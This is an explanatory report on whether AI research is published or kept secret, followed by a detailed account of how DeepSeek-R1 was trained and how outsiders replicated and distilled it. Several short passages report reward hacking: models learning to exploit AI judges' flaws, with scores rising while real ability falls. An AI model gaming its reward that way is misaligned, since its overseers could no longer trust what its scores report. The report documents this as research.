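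Shevlane and Dafoe suspected that much AI misuse resembles the locks more than the software. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by telephone. They exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. Detectors offer limited help. The makers of Grover, a model that writes fake news so that researchers can study it, removed every article that their detector caught and found the remaining ones harder to detect. The most likely defenders, such as Facebook, employ AI researchers who could probably discover a method without reading about it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

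Their analysis deliberately leaves out the ordinary benefits of science, such as growth and better medicine, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether to publish. It also predates models that can break into computers. That danger falls mostly on the software side of the comparison, where a patch can fix the problem if owners install it in time.

Scientists sometimes excuse a risky paper by saying that another group would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse and tell researchers to ask which rule they would want the whole field to follow. That standard is demanding for a single laboratory, because staying silent while others publish is a sacrifice that prevents little, as OpenAI found in the summer of 2019.

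### The flu papers and the hydrogen bomb

In December 2011 an American advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to remove crucial details from two papers on bird flu. The H5N1 strain had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed between people. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the virus to spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

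In an interview that Bellovin discusses in *Lessons from Suppressing Research*, Fouchier said the request was both pointless and impractical. He said the work needed a specialist team and sophisticated facilities, and that terrorists had easier options, such as growing viruses taken from the wild. Health officials, however, needed the details to know which mutations to watch for. He thought more than 100 organisations and perhaps 1,000 experts should see them, and he expected a secret to get out once more than ten people had it. He had an obvious interest in publishing, and biosecurity experts disagreed with him. But in March 2012 the board reversed its advice after reading revised manuscripts, and the journals published the papers in May and June.

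The US government had gone further in March 1979, when it sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had put it together from interviews and public sources. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone who has never seen a classified document. The government admitted that the individual facts were public but argued that combining them was dangerous. The judge, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction against publication. That September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, that set out much the same ideas. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November.

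Each attempt held the details back for about six months. The flu results were easier to contain, because repeating them took a specialist laboratory and the scientists were willing to negotiate. Morland had pieced his secret together from public facts, which any patient person could do, and the lawsuit made it widely known that there was something to find. The ingredients of an AI method are mostly public, as Morland's were, but using the method at full scale takes equipment that few people own, as the flu experiments did.

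Famous failures don't prove that suppression never works. Reading notes on hazardous information by the charity incubator Nonlinear include the objection that people hear about attempts that backfire but not about those that succeed, so nobody knows the failure rate.

The government has also tried asking researchers to hold work back. In the 1970s the NSA wanted to restrict academic work on cryptography, and a study group recommended that researchers voluntarily submit papers to the agency, which could request changes but not demand them. Bellovin judges in *Lessons from Suppressing Research* that this failed even to slow the field down. He also thinks the country benefited from the failure, because civilian cryptography later put a stop to the cloning of mobile phones, and drug dealers had used cloned phones to make anonymous calls. The 2026 request to AI laboratories to pause their work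 on encryption follows the same approach. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) compares the agency's unpublicised checks on unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime".

The law used against *The Progressive* is still in force. Zhang and Henderson argue that it could cover an open-weight model if users can extract weapon designs from it, even when the model derived them from public sources. The developer of a closed model has a better defence, because it can filter the model's answers.

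### What laboratories publish in 2025 and 2026

Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. One of them said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now" (quoted in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). According to Joshua Berkowitz's blog post *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year and that under the rules staff learn early on what they will be able to publish.

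In 2022, Cottier predicted with 70% confidence that the three leading developers would become more closed. He expected them to protect their lead and intellectual property, avoid regulators' attention, and worry about misuse. OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 in March 2023 fit his prediction.

Patents let a drug company publish a discovery and still own it, but they give AI companies little reason to publish. Google patented parts of the transformer, but according to a researcher quoted in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"; 许, 2026), nobody pays Google for it. The article reports a study of 317 private AI companies worth over $1 billion each. More than half had never led a paper or preprint, and OpenAI alone accounted for almost 40% of the citations. Of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees, eight had led five or more papers. The study did not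 count blog posts and technical reports, where companies now announce most of their models, so it understates how much they disclose, though it does show how little of their work goes through journal peer review.

Information about safety has also become scarcer. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google first published a thin document on Gemini 2.5 Pro and produced a full report only months after releasing the model. Meta's document on Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first one, and OpenAI issued no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

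Most developers that still publish full recipes don't sell access to a leading model. The Allen Institute, which released Olmo 3, is a non-profit, and public institutions built Apertus, a Swiss model released in 2025 with its data and training details. The chip maker NVIDIA publishes training code and much of its data because it earns money when other people train models on its chips. Chinese companies commonly describe their methods and release weights but keep the training data private, as DeepSeek did with R1. A company that is behind can gain users and recruits by being open, and it gives away less than the leader would.

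### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

The strategic argument for secrecy concerns the race between developers more than misuse. Bostrom made it in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which treats openness about code, science, data, capabilities, safety techniques and goals as separate choices. He expected openness to do mostly good in the short run, because ideas are free to copy and more people benefit when everyone can use them. He worried about the period when very advanced AI arrives. A leader six months ahead of its rivals can spend up to six months making its system safe and still finish first. If publishing its research has cut that lead to one month, it has only one month for safety work. Openness about safety techniques and goals does not have this drawback, and Bostrom favoured it. He also recognised that sharing the science makes it harder for one small group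 to monopolise the technology.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to oppose openness for much the same reason but has changed his mind. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he argues that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that China's government will learn what is going on through spying, whatever the public knows. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. In his view, secrecy mainly shuts out the people who might catch a mistake. He expects a company that builds AI as capable as the best human experts to hide it for months, leaving a few dozen people to judge whether it is safe.

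Kokotajlo proposes that companies keep a system's weights private but publish their best internal test scores and their reasons for thinking the system safe, and let at least 10,000 outside researchers study it through a monitored API. The weakness of this proposal is that publishing test scores can speed up rivals by showing them what is possible. In 2020, DeepMind had everything it needed to build large language models except the conviction that they were worth building. Few leading laboratories needed persuading of that by 2026, so Kokotajlo's proposal is more reasonable now than it would have been then. But published scores could still convince rivals to pursue a new kind of capability.

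Secrecy also lets a company change its mind, since it cannot take back what it has published. But one essay in Nonlinear's notes argues that secrecy slowly harms an organisation. The essay says that outsiders cannot point out errors, so staff settle disputes by internal politics, and that the early gains are easier to see than the growing losses. It recommends secrecy only as a rare, short-term measure. An annotator objects that private companies routinely keep product development secret without falling apart, perhaps because the need to make a profit keeps them disciplined. That need does not push a company to publish bad news, however. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind researchers said that the company had held back work showing its own models in a poor light.

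*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that, according to more than two dozen sources, the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Outsiders can check such a warning only if the company lets them examine the models. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised in September that outside evaluators could publish their findings freely. But *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported that both companies pressed until at least early October for strict control over what evaluators published, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic said that this did not describe all its work with reviewers, and that it reserves the right to approve reports only when working with new firms that are still learning how its models work. OpenAI said that it usually removes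 confidential details and that reviewers may say when it has made large cuts.

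## How DeepSeek-R1's method was copied in the open

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of its reasoning model o1. It disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning and that o1 did better when it worked on a problem for longer. It kept the rest of the method secret and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, so rivals had no full chains of thought to study or train on.

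DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with its weights and a paper on how the company had trained it. A week later, Hugging Face announced *Open-R1*, a project to rebuild the model, and described OpenAI's recipe as "a well kept secret" until R1's release. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 solved 65.9% of a set of programming problems and OpenAI's o1 solved 63.4%, but o1 scored higher on a set of hard science questions, 75.7% to 71.5%.

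DeepSeek did not release the training data or the training code, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) overstates R1's openness by calling it "fully open-source". The first version of the R1 paper also left out most of the training settings. DeepSeek gave learning rates, counts of training questions and a cost estimate in an expanded version, which *Nature* published in September 2025. By then outsiders had spent eight months working out their own settings.

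### Training with an answer key

DeepSeek first built R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. The team began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights, and gave it questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a program could check. The team left out mathematical proofs because they were too difficult to check.

DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning between two markers and then give its answer. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and code had to pass a set of tests. The model earned a further reward for using the markers properly. The reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided using a second AI model as the judge because it had seen models learn to exploit a judge's flaws in long training runs.

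To turn these rewards into changes in the weights, DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it had already published in 2024. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. GRPO does without the second model. It has the model answer the same question many times and compares the answers with one another. An answer i with reward Rᵢ gets an "advantage" Aᵢ:

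Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

DeepSeek collected 16 answers to each question. Suppose that 4 are right and 12 are wrong, and ignore the reward for format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training adjusts the weights to increase the following quantity, where G is the number of answers:

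J = (1/G) × Σᵢ [ min( rᵢAᵢ , clip(rᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ ) − β × KLᵢ ]

The ratio rᵢ is the probability that the updated model writes answer i, divided by the probability the model gave that answer when it wrote it. If an update makes a correct answer 1.1 times as likely, that answer's term rises from 1.73 to 1.91. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, the term stops growing at 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08, so making the answer 1.5 times as likely in one step raises the term no further than making it 1.2 times as likely. KLᵢ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. DeepSeek set β to only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps.

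R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions and 512 answers. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The first version of the paper gave 71.0%.) Its answers grew to thousands of tokens. After about 8,000 steps, the word "wait" suddenly became common in them, as the model stopped to check its work. DeepSeek called one such passage an "aha moment". The run took about 198 hours on 512 chips, or $202,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

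### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to read, and DeepSeek wanted a product. The remaining stages took about 80 hours on the same chips.

To make the first supervised examples, the team had R1-Zero solve thousands of problems and kept the answers that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational first person, a language model rewrote the rest in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek said it chose this style mainly because users find such reasoning more engaging, and warned that it could lead them to trust the model more than they should. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls R1 the clearest documented recipe of its kind and gives the number of these examples as more than 100,000. The R1 paper mentions thousands, so the quantity is unclear even though the recipe is well documented.

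Fine-tuning on these examples cut the model's AIME score to 59.0%. A round of reinforcement learning brought it back up to 74.0%, even though an extra reward for keeping the reasoning in one language slightly reduced performance. The team then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, including about 600,000 reasoning problems it had solved correctly, which raised the score to 78.1%.

The last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness, which no program can check, so DeepSeek had to use AI judges. It limited them to the last 400 of 1,700 steps because, in a longer run, the judges' scores had kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, less than two points above R1-Zero, but its score on a test of following instructions rose from 46.6% to 83.3%.

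DeepSeek says all these stages cost $294,000. That excludes the base model, which cost millions, and outsiders dispute the company's wider cost figures. DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller models made by Alibaba and Meta, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights each, and released those too.

Anyone who wanted to copy R1 could therefore either rerun the reinforcement learning on a base model of their choosing, or download R1, have it solve problems, and train another model on its written reasoning.

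### Rerunning the reinforcement learning

Within days of R1's release, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published *TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The group trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on the numbers game from the television show *Countdown*, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. A program can check an answer to this game instantly. The model learned to try combinations and check them, and the training cost less than $30. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reported this as a claim to have reproduced R1, but the group had reproduced only one effect, in one game, on a model less than a two-hundredth of R1's size. Even so, this showed that the method did not depend on anything specific to DeepSeek's laboratory.

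Larger attempts followed within two months. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys them and compares their data, algorithms and scores. In one, SimpleRL-Zero, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology trained a Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion weights on 8,000 problems, and the model scored 36.7% on AIME 2024.

Two projects used Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion weights. DeepSeek had tried its own recipe on this model and scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, which allows a rare like-for-like comparison. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), from the Chinese company StepFun, reached 48.1% with 129,000 questions and a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek. It used plain PPO, with no penalty for drifting from a reference model, and released its code, data, settings and weights. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance, reached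 50.0% with only 17,000 questions. The ByteDance team had reworded the questions so that every answer was a whole number, which makes marking much more reliable. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a gap of three points amounts to about one problem, and the safest conclusion is that both projects matched DeepSeek.

The replications in the survey all used models smaller than R1-Zero, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The method was public, but few outsiders could devote 512 chips to it for eight days. DeepSeek had also warned that reinforcement learning might do less for small models than training on R1's answers would.

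### Corrections to the formula

Outsiders also found mistakes. In March 2025 three groups published versions of GRPO that fixed the same flaw.

In practice the algorithm scores an answer token by token and then divides by the answer's length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 is therefore penalized by 0.00058 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long, but by only a tenth of that at 10,000 tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that this teaches a model to make its wrong answers longer. DeepSeek had presented the growing length of R1-Zero's answers as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer, but Liu and colleagues argue that the formula may account for some of the growth. They found the same division by length in several popular implementations of PPO.

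They also objected to dividing by the standard deviation, because it gives much more weight to questions that the model nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right. When 8 of 16 answers are right, a right answer has an advantage of 1.00. When only 1 is right, it has 3.87. Without the division, the figures would be 0.50 and 0.94. Their version, "Dr. GRPO", drops both divisions. They used it to train a 7-billion-weight Qwen mathematics model to 43.3% on AIME 2024 in 27 hours on eight chips, or 216 chip-hours, compared with about 101,000 for R1-Zero.

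Yu and colleagues approached the length problem from the opposite direction, arguing that each token in a long answer counted for too little. Their algorithm averages over all tokens in a group of answers, as does the version in *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which reran the R1-Zero recipe on a range of open base models. Yu and colleagues also discarded any question for which the model's answers were all right or all wrong, since every advantage is then zero. They raised the upper limit on rᵢ so that unusual word choices could gain probability faster. Otherwise a model's answers to a question tended to become nearly identical, which left the algorithm little to compare.

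GRPO was the most distinctive part of R1's published recipe, but also one of the easiest to replace. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the many variants differ little in theory. Several projects dropped the drift penalty without harm, and one team got better results from PPO than from GRPO on a set of logic puzzles.

### Training on R1's reasoning instead

Hugging Face planned to rebuild R1 in three steps: reproduce the small distilled models, then the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, then the full training sequence. The project's page, *Open R1* (2025), lists the first step as complete on 26 May 2025, four months after the project began. By then the team had released 350,000 checked worked answers from R1. A 7-billion-weight model trained on these scored 52.7% on AIME 2024, against 51.3% for DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size. On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, it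 scored 89.0% against 93.5%. The page does not list the other two steps as complete.

Hugging Face also remeasured DeepSeek's distilled models. Most scores were close to the published ones, but a 70-billion-parameter model scored 63.0% on AIME, where DeepSeek had reported 70.0%. DeepSeek had not reported how many answers per question it averaged for each test, which Hugging Face thinks probably explains the differences.

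Other groups tested how few examples were enough. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) took an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B and trained it further on 1,000 varied, difficult questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini. They also used a method called budget forcing. When the model was about to stop reasoning, the program added the word "Wait" to make it continue, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 50% to 57%. A later version, s1.1, used R1's reasoning in place of Gemini's, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

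The trick did not work on every model. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) reports testing a similar procedure on models distilled from R1. Average reasoning length grew from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens, and accuracy fell steadily, often because the extra text overwrote useful work.

The survey makes it possible to set these results beside the reinforcement learning runs. All the models in this table have 32 billion weights.

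| Model | Training method | Training examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero recipe on Qwen | Reinforcement learning | Not published | 47.0% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 129,000 | 48.1% |
| DAPO | Reinforcement learning | 17,000 | 50.0% |
| s1.1 | R1's reasoning | 1,000 | 56.7% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | R1's reasoning | 17,000 | 63.3% |
| OpenThoughts | R1's reasoning | 114,000 | 68.0% |
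| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen | R1's reasoning | 800,000 | 72.6% |
| AM | R1's reasoning | 1.4 million | 72.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 | R1's reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 800,000, then 105,000 | 79.7% |

Training a 32-billion-weight model on 1,000 examples of R1's reasoning raised its score more than any of the three reinforcement learning runs in the table did. With 1.4 million examples, the score was 16 points higher, or about five problems, but the starting models were not identical, so the extra data does not account for the whole difference. Skywork, a Chinese developer, combined the approaches by training DeepSeek's distilled model further with reinforcement learning. The resulting model matched R1 on this test at about a twentieth of the size, but scored lower on the following year's contest, at 69.0%.

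Any of these scores may be too high. Only two of the projects that trained on written reasoning reported checking their data thoroughly for copies of the test questions, and one of those found MATH-500 problems in several popular open datasets.

### What the base model could already do

Because the weights of DeepSeek-V3-Base were public, Liu and colleagues could test the model on 500 mathematics problems as it was before reinforcement learning turned it into R1-Zero. It already wrote "wait", "aha" and "verify the problem" in a fair number of its answers. Reinforcement learning made this behaviour more frequent, but answers in which R1-Zero stopped to reflect were not necessarily more accurate.

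DeepSeek's expanded paper helps explain why. V3-Base was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning. Some of the web pages in its training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it included unintentionally.

The starting point matters just as much in the replications, most of which used Qwen2.5 models. Base models normally need a prompt in a particular format to answer questions. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did best when given only the question, and suspect that Alibaba had already trained them on questions joined to answers. A 7-billion-weight Qwen mathematics model scored 69.0% on MATH-500 with no special format, 50.6% with Alibaba's format and 0.0% with the format from the R1 paper. After reinforcement learning it scored 80.0%, a gain of 11, 29 or 80 points depending on which starting score is used.

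Xiaomi's results also suggest that the base model matters. The company pre-trained its own 7-billion-weight base model, MiMo, and then ran reinforcement learning on 130,000 problems. MiMo reached 56.4% on AIME 2024, above the 43.3% that Liu and colleagues got from a Qwen model of the same size, and above the three 32-billion-weight models in the table that were trained with reinforcement learning alone. But the algorithms and data also differed, and these can affect scores. VAPO, another reinforcement learning run on Qwen2.5-32B, reached 60.4%, about ten points more than DAPO got from the same base model. So the base model may not account for all of MiMo's 13-point lead over Liu and colleagues' model.

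### Rewards at random

In 2025 a group led by Shao trained a Qwen model with random rewards, which did not depend on whether its answers were right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, the model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, about three-quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards.

When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment, the Qwen base model improved again, but a Llama model hardly changed or got worse, and a Qwen model already trained to follow instructions gained little. Most of the base model's gain also disappeared on AIME 2025, a contest held after the Qwen model came out.

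Researchers have offered three explanations. Shao's group suspected the clipping in GRPO, which cuts off some updates and not others. This can favour whatever a model already tends to do, and Qwen tends to reason by writing code, which works well on these problems.

Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reproduce the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new test, only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation and identifies layers of the network that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall.

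*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a third explanation, that random rewards help only if the starting model is strong enough. It argues that the clipping effect is too small to teach a model anything, that random rewards can help models other than Qwen's, and that training mostly changes how varied a model's answers are.

*Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) instead uses the effect to measure what a model could already do. In one experiment, its team trained models on strings of random tokens, with and without an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and decided the rewards by coin toss. The results differed sharply between the two versions, even though the reward carried no information in either.

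These findings cast more doubt on the small replications than on R1. A Qwen model that improves on MATH-500 may be recalling problems or getting used to the test's format. DeepSeek's best defence is R1-Zero's score of 88.1% on China's 2024 national mathematics olympiad, which took place after V3-Base's training data ended in July 2024. AIME 2024 is weaker evidence because it took place in February, before that cutoff. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions word for word but conceded that this method misses paraphrases.

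### New ability or better odds

DeepSeek presented R1-Zero as a model that had developed reasoning strategies by itself. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether reinforcement learning gives models any abilities they did not already have.

They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its average score is 2% with one attempt and 99.4% (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶) with 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning then raises its success rate on one problem to 60% and lowers it on the other to zero, its average score rises to 30% with one attempt but falls to 50% with 256, because it can no longer solve the second problem.

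Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, coding and questions about images, in several families of models. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in an easy test. For 24 of 25 problems, the base model had reached the answer through valid reasoning at least once. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at finding good answers it can already reach and can narrow the range of problems it can solve, whereas training on a stronger model's reasoning can teach it something new.

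*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training that presents problems in a planned order. One of the coding models that Yue and colleagues tested had also trained for only 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, and they suggested that longer training and richer tasks might give a different result. Their finding describes the open reinforcement learning of early 2025 and does not set a limit on the method.

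The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. DeepSeek's paper concludes that base models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes s1's success with 1,000 examples to mean that the ability is latent in the weights. The remaining dispute is partly about what counts as an ability. Someone who can easily check answers may be content with a model that is right once in 50 attempts, but for most purposes a model that is right 60% of the time has an ability that the other lacks.

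How much the base model contributes matters a good deal for the spread of AI techniques. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the model gained in pre-training, then R1's recipe is about as useful as the base model a copier can get. Most of the early copiers could use the recipe only because Alibaba had already released Qwen's weights openly.

### What later recipes kept

Later developers kept the general order of R1's stages. Alibaba followed it for its larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi for MiMo, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The South Korean company LG trained EXAONE 4.0 to reason at length or simply chat, as needed, then trained it on preferences and with reinforcement learning, including on tasks that used software tools.

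The open projects also settled several things that DeepSeek's paper had left unclear. Rewarding correct answers is enough, without a separate reward for format, because the model soon learns the format from a good prompt. The drift penalty is optional, and in some runs it limited the model's improvement. The choice of questions matters more. Several teams first tested their questions on an existing model and kept those it sometimes got right, because a model learns nothing from questions it always solves, and questions it never solves often have a wrong answer in the key. Skywork showed that reinforcement learning also works well on a model already trained on another model's reasoning.

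The method has also spread to tasks far from mathematics that can be scored automatically. Zhang and colleagues describe a system for repairing software that is rewarded for writing fixes similar to those programmers adopted, and others for translation and for predicting the products of chemical reactions. A model with only 350 million weights learned to write passable verse from rewards for line length, capital letters and the absence of repetition. Tencent extended the approach to 638,000 university examination questions with free-form answers by having a language model mark them. That brings back a problem DeepSeek had with its own AI judges, because a model in training can learn to get high marks without getting better at the task.

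## How training on another model's answers transfers its abilities

The small Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek released alongside R1 learned to reason by predicting, token by token, what R1 had written, without any reinforcement learning. In the original form of distillation, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible output, which carry far more information than the text alone.

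### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to transfer the performance of a large, slow network to a small one that Google could run for many users. They worked with classifiers, networks that assign an image or a sound to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier gives every class a score and turns the scores into probabilities. They noticed that the probabilities of the wrong classes contain information that the correct label alone doesn't. Given a picture of a BMW, for example, a network may assign "garbage truck" a tiny probability that is still many times larger than the one it assigns "carrot".

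The formula that turns scores into probabilities is

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of class i and T is a "temperature", normally 1. Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are 99.75%, 0.25% and 0.005%, and the last two are so close to zero that they hardly affect the student's training. At a temperature of 5 they become 70%, 21% and 9%. The order is the same, but the student can now learn from it.

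The student trains at the same raised temperature to minimize

L = (1 − w) × T² × [ −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ ] + w × [ −log q*ᶜ ]

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the teacher's and the student's softened probabilities, and q*ᶜ is the student's probability for the correct class at a temperature of 1. The first part is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second part falls as the student's probability for the correct class rises, and the team got its best results with a small weight w on this part. Raising the temperature shrinks the effect of the first part by a factor of T², so the formula multiplies that part by T² to compensate.

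On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one, trained alone, made 146. The small network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the probabilities the large one assigned to each digit. In another experiment, every 3 was removed from the small network's training material. After an adjustment to a single number, it still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like only from the probability of being a 3 that the large network gave to images of other digits.

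### When an API returns only text

A language model is a classifier as well. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, and draws one. Anyone who holds the weights can read all of those probabilities, but an API usually returns only the token that the model drew. The student then trains with the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning:

L = −(1/N) × Σₙ log q(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

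In this formula, x is the question, yₙ is the nth token of the teacher's answer, and q is the probability the student assigns to that token after reading everything before it. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) calls this method "hard" distillation and gives two reasons why it dominates. The probabilities from proprietary models are often unavailable, and different model families split text into tokens differently, so their probabilities cannot be matched directly.

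If the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60%, "therefore" 30% and "wait" 10% at some point in a calculation, training on the full probabilities shows the student all three options, while a sampled answer contains only one. If the student saw the same passage thousands of times, with a new sample each time, the average text-only loss would about equal the loss with full probabilities. But long passages almost never repeat, so the student gets one sample per position. A continuation with a 1% probability needs 69 samples to have an even chance of appearing once. Training on text therefore transfers the teacher's likely choices but misses most of the finer differences in probability, and only a large quantity of text can recover some of them.

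Distillation in the technical sense is impossible through an API, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a 2026 post in Interconnects, the newsletter of Nathan Lambert, who works on Olmo. The post prefers the name "synthetic data".

How much a student model learns from a text also depends on how much of its working the teacher writes down. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a student that trains on bare answers gets at most three digits per problem and has to go from question to result in one step. R1's worked solutions to mathematics problems averaged 6,094 tokens. Each token helps train the student in what to try, what to calculate next or when to check, and a small model can manage most of these steps. Writing out the steps also helps when the student is in use, because the model runs its whole network once for every token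 and so does more computation before it answers.

### Copying the style without the ability

In 2023 several open projects said they had nearly matched ChatGPT by fine-tuning an open model on its replies. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), with discouraging results. They fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online.

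About 70 crowd workers compared the answers blind and judged roughly 70% of the imitation model's outputs to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem solving, the imitation models did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse, however much data the team added. When asked how one learning algorithm improves on another, the best imitation model copied the structure of ChatGPT's answer, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but got the content completely wrong. Raters who did not know the subject missed such errors.

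Imitation worked much better on narrow tasks. A model trained only on ChatGPT's answers to questions about Wikipedia facts quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that kind of question. Starting from a larger base model also improved results on all tasks. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT's broad ability came from pre-training, which a dataset a thousand times smaller could not replace.

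Two years later, 1,000 examples of R1's reasoning were enough to greatly improve a 32-billion-weight Qwen model's results on AIME, so the quantity of data was not the main limit on the 2023 models. A typical ChatGPT reply gave conclusions, which help with little beyond the question asked, while a worked solution shows the student a procedure it can apply to other problems using facts it already has. The base model also mattered. Qwen2.5 had learned far more mathematics than the LLaMA of 2023, which supports the 2023 advice to improve the base model.

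Facts still transfer poorly. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it describes as distilled from the company's larger ones, often do worse on tasks that need a lot of knowledge. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) found something similar with students of under a billion weights that learned to write summaries. A reasoning teacher raised summary quality by 18.7 points, while a non-reasoning teacher of the same size raised it by a negligible 0.6. But the reasoning teacher's students scored slightly lower than the others on faithfulness to the source, 73.1 against 77.8, a gap that could be chance.

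### What R1 passed on to smaller models

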